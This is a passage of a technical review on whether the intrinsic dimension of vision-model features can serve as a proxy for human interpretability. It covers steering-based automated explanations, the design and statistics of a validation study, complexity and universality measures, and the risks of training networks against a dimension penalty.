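Collecting human descriptions for thousands of features is expensive, but *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) shows how a program can produce and test them. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders with 8,192 directions on the vision parts of Gemma 3 and InternVL3, two models that accept both images and text. They then compared three ways of explaining a direction:

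- **Top images:** the model sees the five images that activate the feature most strongly and describes what they have in common.
- **Steering:** the model sees a blank white image while the researchers add the feature's direction to its internal activations, and it describes what it "sees".
- **Combined:** the model sees the five images while the researchers add the direction.

To test an explanation, they gave it to an image generator and measured how strongly the new images activated the feature. The score is the probability that a generated image activates the feature more than a random photograph, so 0.5 is chance. On Gemma 3, explanations from steering scored 0.68, those from images with heatmaps scored 0.79, and those from the combined method scored 0.84. The results for InternVL3 were 0.66, 0.78 and 0.83.

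A vague explanation is less likely to pass this test than to pass one that uses only activating images. If a feature for striped fur is explained as "an animal", many of the generated animals will fail to activate it. But random photographs are still easy alternatives. Adding images of plain fur or striped cloth would show whether the explanation identifies the right combination of properties.

The top-image method also has a bias that could distort a comparison with dimension. The researchers examined the 300 features for which steering and top images differed most in how well the explained region overlapped the active region. In Gemma 3, explanations from heatmaps named an animal for 125 features that steering had identified as background. Hiding the inactive parts of the images reduced the number to 23. These features were not a random sample, so the overall error rate is probably lower.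 But backgrounds such as foliage and tangled branches are likely to have high-dimensional patches. If a program misnames backgrounds more often than objects, high-dimensional features will seem harder to describe even when people have good words for them.

Steering needs no example images and takes one pass through the model per feature, so a researcher could compare dimension with explanation quality across an entire dictionary. With 8,192 features, even a correlation of 0.02 would be close to statistical significance, so the size of the correlation would matter more than whether it was significant. People would still need to describe a sample of the features, because a language model may use technical terms that most people don't know, or may lack words for patterns that seldom appear in captions. Explanations improved as the language model grew from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters,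 so a feature that a small model cannot explain may still be possible to describe.

Researchers could use blocks to test both kinds of description by steering the model to a dozen positions within one block and comparing the explanations. Words that appear at every position would name the set, and words that change with position would describe its members. In InceptionV1's block of curves, the images differed only in orientation. A model might correctly answer "curve" each time but never mention the angle, which is the feature's only degree of freedom.

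## Using intrinsic dimension as a proxy for interpretability

A proxy is worth using if it gives nearly the same answer as the measurement it replaces and takes less effort. Intrinsic dimension would replace tests in which people describe a feature or predict where it will respond. It only needs to rank features in the same order as people do, so a consistent bias in the estimates does no harm. For example, an estimator that gives 9 for a true dimension of 10 and 25 for a true dimension of 40 still ranks the two correctly. But the ranking has to hold in layers and models that researchers did not use to develop the method, because a proxy that needs new human scores for every model saves no effort. Intrinsic dimension also has to provide information that easier-to-compute measures, such as how often a feature is active, do not.

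Using intrinsic dimension instead of human participants would save less money than one might expect. Colin and colleagues paid their participants $2.95 each, or about $1,300 in total, for responses covering about 6,000 features. Estimating dimension requires no participants, but it can require a thousand or more patches per feature. The proxy would be most useful for tasks too large or frequent for people, such as checking a whole dictionary after every stage of training.

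### Designing a validation study

A researcher could start with one layer of one model, estimate the dimension of the patches that activate each feature, sort the features into ten equal groups by dimension, and draw 30 from each. These 300 features would cover the full range of dimensions and still represent the layer. People who do not know the estimates would then take the click and description tests. The researcher could summarize the results with the rank correlation between dimension and test score, which uses each value's rank instead of the value itself and runs from −1 to 1. The correlation should be negative if low-dimensional features are easier to understand.

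A sample of 300 gives only a rough answer. The usual confidence interval for a correlation r from n features relies on the quantity

z = ½ log[(1 + r)/(1 − r)],

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.20, z is 0.203 and the 95 percent margin is 1.96/√297, or 0.114. Converting the limits back gives an interval from 0.09 to 0.31. (For −0.20, the signs reverse.) Dimension would then account for somewhere between 1 and 10 percent of the variation in people's rankings. With 1,200 features, the interval would narrow to between 0.15 and 0.25. The formula assumes that the features are independent, but directions that split one family of curves are nearly copies of one another, so the study should draw only one or two from each family.

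How much noise weakens the correlation depends on the reliability of both measurements:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the estimates × reliability of the scores),

where reliability is the correlation between two repeats of the same measurement. With reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, a true correlation of −0.40 would appear as −0.24. In a pilot study, Colin and colleagues found that testing more features did more to stabilise a model's average score than testing each feature more often. Repetition matters more when the aim is to compare individual features, since a single click is weak evidence about any one of them.

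Differences between layers could create a false correlation between dimension and click score. Suppose features in a middle layer have an average dimension of 20 and an average click score of 60, while those in a late layer average 8 and 80. Pooling the layers gives a negative correlation even if dimension and score are unrelated within each one. Ranking features within each layer removes this effect. Patch size also affects the dimension estimate, so the researcher should use crops with the same number of pixels and repeat the analysis at a second size.

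Frequently active features supply more patches, which lie closer together and change the estimate of intrinsic dimension. Using the same number of patches for every feature reduces this effect, but the analysis should still adjust for activation frequency. Colin and colleagues' limit on activation frequency excluded only about 7 to 90 candidates per model.

A partial correlation can adjust for locality, which went with higher scores across models. Let a be the correlation between dimension and score, b the correlation between dimension and locality, and c the correlation between score and locality. The correlation that remains after adjusting for locality is

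(a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²)).

If a is −0.20, b is −0.50 and c is 0.40, the result is zero. Dimension would then predict people's scores only because local features tend to have fewer degrees of freedom, so it would be simpler to measure locality directly.

After choosing an estimator and a number of neighbours, the researcher should fix both and test them on new layers and models. The most demanding test compares two predictions of people's scores for new features. One uses only easily computed measures, such as activation frequency, locality, linear dimension and the similarity of the top images, and the other adds intrinsic dimension to them.

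### Degrees of freedom and the work of extracting a feature

The complexity score K that Fel and colleagues introduced in 2024 is another candidate for the same job. It is one minus the average information about a feature that a linear readout obtains from each layer, so features that become readable late have high scores. The information at layer ℓ is

Iℓ = Var(z) × R²ℓ,

where z is the feature's strength and R²ℓ is the share of its variance that the readout predicts from that layer. Suppose a feature has a variance of 1 and a network has four layers. If the readout predicts 90, 90, 95 and 100 percent of the variance, K is 0.06. If it predicts 0, 10, 30 and 100 percent, K is 0.65. One sentence in the paper describes higher scores as more accessible, but the formula and the appendix give complex features the higher scores.

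The variance term could distort comparisons between features. A feature with a variance of 0.5 gets a K of 0.5 even if every layer predicts it perfectly. Fel and colleagues expect variances near 1, but a rarely active feature could have a much lower variance. Rescaling every feature to a variance of 1 would avoid this distortion.

The researchers scored 10,000 features, ten for each ImageNet class, using 20,000 images, then grouped the features into 150 clusters and looked closely at 30. Watermarks were among the simple clusters, and whiskers and insect legs were the most complex. Complex features tended to appear later in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5, and their responses changed more when the researchers added noise to the images. By the end of training, the network relied mostly on simple features, which it had not done after the first pass through the data. Removing the most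 complex features still reduced performance noticeably, although most of them contributed little individually.

Like intrinsic dimension, K requires no human judgment, and Fel and colleagues did not test whether people understood the simple features better. The two measures can disagree in both directions:

| | Network extracts it early (low K) | Network extracts it late (high K) |
|---|---|---|
| Patches vary in few ways | Clear sky, which varies mainly in colour and a gentle gradient | A curve of fixed size and contrast, which varies mainly in angle |
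| Patches vary in many ways | Watermarks, which differ in wording, lettering and position | Ears, which differ in species, pose, fur and lighting |

The table's columns use the study's scores, while its rows are estimates based on how such patches look. All four cells contain features with ordinary names, so neither measure separates features that people can name from those they can't. But these examples come from clusters that researchers could recognise, so features without names are probably under-represented.

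Another measure is how many neurons someone would have to read at once. In *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, a layer scores 1 if every piece of information about the correct label is available from a single neuron, and more if some of it requires combinations. The score fell from layer to layer in a small network that recognised digits. This measure is closer to what matters for someone who inspects neurons one at a time, but the full calculation is practical only for about five neurons, because the number of terms grows from 7,579 for five to more than 7.8 million for six.

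### How dimension changes from layer to layer

Most evidence about dimension in vision networks concerns whole layers. In 2019, Alessio Ansuini and colleagues found that the estimated dimension of a trained image classifier's activations rises through the early layers, then falls to its lowest values near the output. The pattern appeared across architectures, and networks with a lower dimension in the final layer classified new images more accurately. During training, the final layer's dimension fell steadily as accuracy rose. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) summarises their results.

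Schulte and Rügamer proved that nearly all common layers cannot increase the true dimension, so the rise in estimated dimension in the early layers cannot be a rise in true dimension. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) therefore treats such profiles as evidence about the geometry of the activations and the sensitivity of the estimator. Schulte and Rügamer also found that layer width did not explain the pattern in vision models.

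One likely cause is a single high-variance direction that dominates the measurement. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out that multiplying one coordinate of a set by a large factor can reduce its measured dimension to one. For example, ten independent directions with equal variance have a participation ratio of 10. Stretching one of them tenfold multiplies its variance by 100 and lowers the ratio to 1.2. If a later layer discards the stretched direction, the ratio rises to 9, although the true dimension has fallen from 10 to 9.

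Overall brightness could be such a direction in photographs. *Prune and distill* (Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues, 2022) found that training made individual units of VGG-16, an image classifier, lose most of their information about brightness in the first layer. Information about contrast peaked in the third layer and about edge orientation in the fifth, and both then fell below their levels in an untrained network. This fits the explanation, but the researchers did not remove brightness from the images and measure the dimension again.

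They also found a rise and fall in intrinsic dimension in the visual cortex of rats. They analysed recordings of 771 neurons in four areas while the rats saw 38 views of each of ten objects. The TwoNN estimate was lowest in the first area, highest in the third and lower again in the fourth. The order stayed the same when they varied the number of neurons, though four areas and 380 images are limited evidence for a curve. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, which used artificial data, the dimension fell at every layer, so the initial rise is not inevitable.

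These profiles can help compare whole layers or networks, but they can't rank the features within a layer because each layer has only one value. They are also useful for planning a validation study, since they show how strongly the choice of layer can affect an estimate.

### Low local dimension and high global dimension

Whole-layer studies also relate dimension to alignment, meaning how well one system's responses match another's. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, mainly studied 60 versions of ConvNeXt, a family of convolutional networks. Using photographs that people had viewed in a brain scanner, they tested how well a linear model could predict the brain responses, and the activations of the most accurate network, from each network's activations. Networks with a lower dimension, estimated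 by the Levina–Bickel method with 100 neighbours, did better on both tests and classified ImageNet photographs more accurately.

Network size could explain part of this, because larger networks had lower dimensions (a correlation of −0.76 with the logarithm of the number of parameters) and also did better on both tests. The relationship also weakened, and sometimes changed sign, when Yu and colleagues used more neighbours. When they extended the study to 51 networks of four types, they used 50 neighbours for accuracy and alignment between networks but 1,000 for alignment with the brain, choosing these values from their earlier results. Choosing the number of neighbours this way can make a correlation look stronger than it is, and a neighbourhood of 1,000 images is hard to call local. There is also an inconsistency in the sign of the correlation between dimension and brain alignment, which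 is the main finding. The main text reports it as negative, but an appendix describes it as positive in all eight participants, which may be a slip.

Other work suggests the opposite. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* cites a 2024 study by Elmoznino and Bonner in which vision models with higher-dimensional representations of natural images predicted brain responses better. That study used effective dimension, a linear measure of the whole set of activations.

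Both results can hold because local and global dimension measure different things. A network could place photographs in 50 tight clusters, each in its own direction, and let the photographs within a cluster vary in three ways. Its local dimension is 3 if each photograph's neighbours all come from the same cluster. Its participation ratio, which measures global dimension, is about 49 because the cluster centres spread almost all the variance equally over 49 directions. A second network that spreads the same photographs through a single ten-dimensional cloud scores 10 on both measures. The first network has the lower local dimension and the higher global dimension, and it might predict brain responses better if the brain also separates those 50 kinds of image.

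This shows that the findings are compatible, but not that real networks work this way. Yu and colleagues did find that their estimates fell as neighbourhoods grew, and their plots of the activations showed clusters. But their global measure was the same nearest-neighbour estimate with more neighbours, and that estimate could be low for a set of clusters even if the participation ratio is high. Calculating both kinds of dimension for the same networks and brain recordings would be a direct test.

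Results for language are harder to reconcile with those of Yu and colleagues. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* used Gride, a nearest-neighbour method, and still found that layers with a higher dimension predicted brain scans better, with a rank correlation of 0.72 across nine language and speech models. Training models to predict the brain also raised their dimension. This study compared layers within a model, whereas Yu and colleagues compared vision networks with one another. A low dimension is therefore not a general sign of alignment with the brain.

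### From dimension to alignment to interpretability

It is tempting to combine two results. Yu and colleagues found that networks with a low local dimension were better aligned, and Colin and colleagues found that models better aligned with people had more interpretable features. Low dimension would then seem to imply interpretability, but correlations don't chain in this way. If dimension correlates with alignment at a and alignment correlates with interpretability at b, the correlation between dimension and interpretability can lie anywhere in the range

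ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

With a = −0.5 and b = 0.5, the range is −1 to 0.5, so networks with a higher dimension could be more interpretable. The sign is certain only if a² + b² is greater than 1. Colin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between coarse-grained alignment and click scores. With b = 0.84, a would have to be below −0.54 for the sign to be certain. But that correlation comes from six models, and its 95 percent interval is 0.09 to 0.98. At the lower end, a would have to be almost exactly −1.

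The formula also requires all three correlations to come from the same networks and the same measure of alignment. Yu and colleagues measured how well networks predict brain scans or other networks, while Colin and colleagues compared models with people's judgments. Even within the second study, the correlation with click scores depended on the type of alignment. It was only 0.14 for whether the model relied on the same image regions as people, and −0.41 for one set of judgments about fine visual similarity.

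The same two studies can also be used to argue the opposite. Networks with a lower dimension were more accurate on ImageNet, and more accurate models tended to have lower click scores, although the latter correlation (−0.48) was not significant. Together, these results would imply that low dimension goes with worse interpretability. Neither argument is sound. Both also rely on averages over whole networks, and a relationship between averages may be absent or reversed among the features of one network.

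### Features that many models share

A feature's interpretability could also be predicted from whether the feature recurs in other models, instead of from its intrinsic dimension. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026), which includes human judgments of individual features, compared 162 networks using 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. For each network, the researchers calculated how similarly it represented every pair of photographs, then broke the table of similarities into 50 components. Each component gives a photograph a single number, which might measure how strongly it resembles food. Mahner and colleagues call the components dimensions, but they are closer to features than to degrees of freedom.

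They then matched the components of every pair of networks and scored each component's universality, which is how closely its values agree with those of its matches in the other networks. The scores are corrected for chance, so 0 means no more agreement than between unrelated components, and 1 means perfect agreement. The 8,100 scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54.

For each of 1,059 components, online participants viewed the 64 photographs with the highest values and chose whether the photographs shared an object or idea, a visual appearance, both or neither. They chose "neither" for 78 percent of the least universal components and 4 percent of the most universal. For 80 percent of the most universal components, they saw a shared object or idea, with or without a shared appearance. More universal components were also more interpretable in three earlier parts of the networks.

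This is stronger evidence about individual features than exists for intrinsic dimension, though the test was easier than writing a description or predicting a response. Participants agreed moderately, and a typical participant chose the majority label 67 percent of the time. The photographs show everyday objects, which favours features that follow familiar categories. Universality correlated at 0.63 with how well a component separated the object categories, so people may have found the universal components clear largely because the categories have names. A clear feature for an unusual texture could have low universality if few networks learn it.

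Universal components are also not necessarily more important than others. On average, removing a universal component damaged a network's table of similarities no more than removing one specific to that network. Researchers who explained only the universal components would leave out much of what a network represents.

Measuring universality requires other networks, but not necessarily 162 of them. The ranking of networks by average universality stayed almost the same when random samples of 32 were used (correlation 0.97). A validation study could therefore include universality among the measures that take less computation, and test whether dimension still predicts people's scores among equally universal features. If it does not, the case for estimating dimension would be weak.

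### Training a model to lower the score

Even a valid proxy can fail once a model is trained to improve its score on it. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work that used intrinsic dimension as a regulariser, a term in the training objective, to improve the representations of networks that learn without labels. This shows that a network can be trained on its own estimated dimension, although the work did not aim to improve interpretability. If a developer penalised dimension in the hope of making features clearer, the network could reduce the penalty without making the features easier for people to understand.

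If the penalty applied to the dimension of a block's activations, the network could reduce it without becoming easier to interpret. Stretching one direction tenfold would lower the participation ratio from 10 to 1.2, as in the earlier example, and the next layer could divide by ten to reverse the stretch, so the network would keep the same information. Dividing each direction by its own spread before measuring dimension would prevent this, but it would also give noise the same weight as real variation.

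A penalty on the dimension of the activating patches is harder to evade by stretching, because the network cannot change the pixels. The network could still lower the dimension by changing which patches activate the feature. For example, a curve detector could respond to a narrower range of angles and sizes until its patches were nearly identical. The network would then need many more detectors to cover the same curves, so a person would have more features to study.

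The penalty could also remove features that people understand well. Dogs and many textures have names despite their high dimension, and a network penalized for high dimension might replace a dog detector with several that each respond to one breed in one pose. The penalty might lower accuracy too. Fel and colleagues found in 2024 that complex features mattered little individually but contributed to accuracy together, and the same may be true of high-dimensional features.

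Keeping the dimension score out of the training objective avoids these problems. Developers who still want to train on it should check the result with human tests and compare how many features each network needs to reconstruct its activations equally well. If the score improves but the human results don't, training has lowered the score without making the network easier to understand.

### Dimension as a first filter

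A weak proxy can still help researchers decide which features to examine first. Suppose the correlation between dimension and people's interpretability scores is −0.20, and a researcher keeps the third of features with the lowest dimension. If both quantities have roughly bell-shaped distributions, about 59 percent of the kept features will be easier to understand than the median feature, compared with 50 percent in a random selection. With a correlation of −0.50, the share would be about 73 percent. A correlation of −0.20 would save some time when there are thousands of features to examine, but it is far too weak to justify labeling any one feature interpretable.

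Dimension may be more useful for choosing the next test than for rejecting features. If a feature has a low dimension, the researcher can look for the few properties that vary and draw artificial images that change them one at a time, as Cammarata and colleagues did with curves. If the estimate is very low, the researcher should also check for duplicate patches. If the dimension is high, the researcher can first ask people to name the feature, since varying dozens of properties one by one would be impractical. Polysemantic units need a separate test whether the dimension is low or high.

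Researchers who use intrinsic dimension to filter features should also have people rate a random sample of features, regardless of dimension. These ratings would let researchers estimate how many interpretable features the filter misses and check whether intrinsic dimension still correlates with interpretability in each new model.
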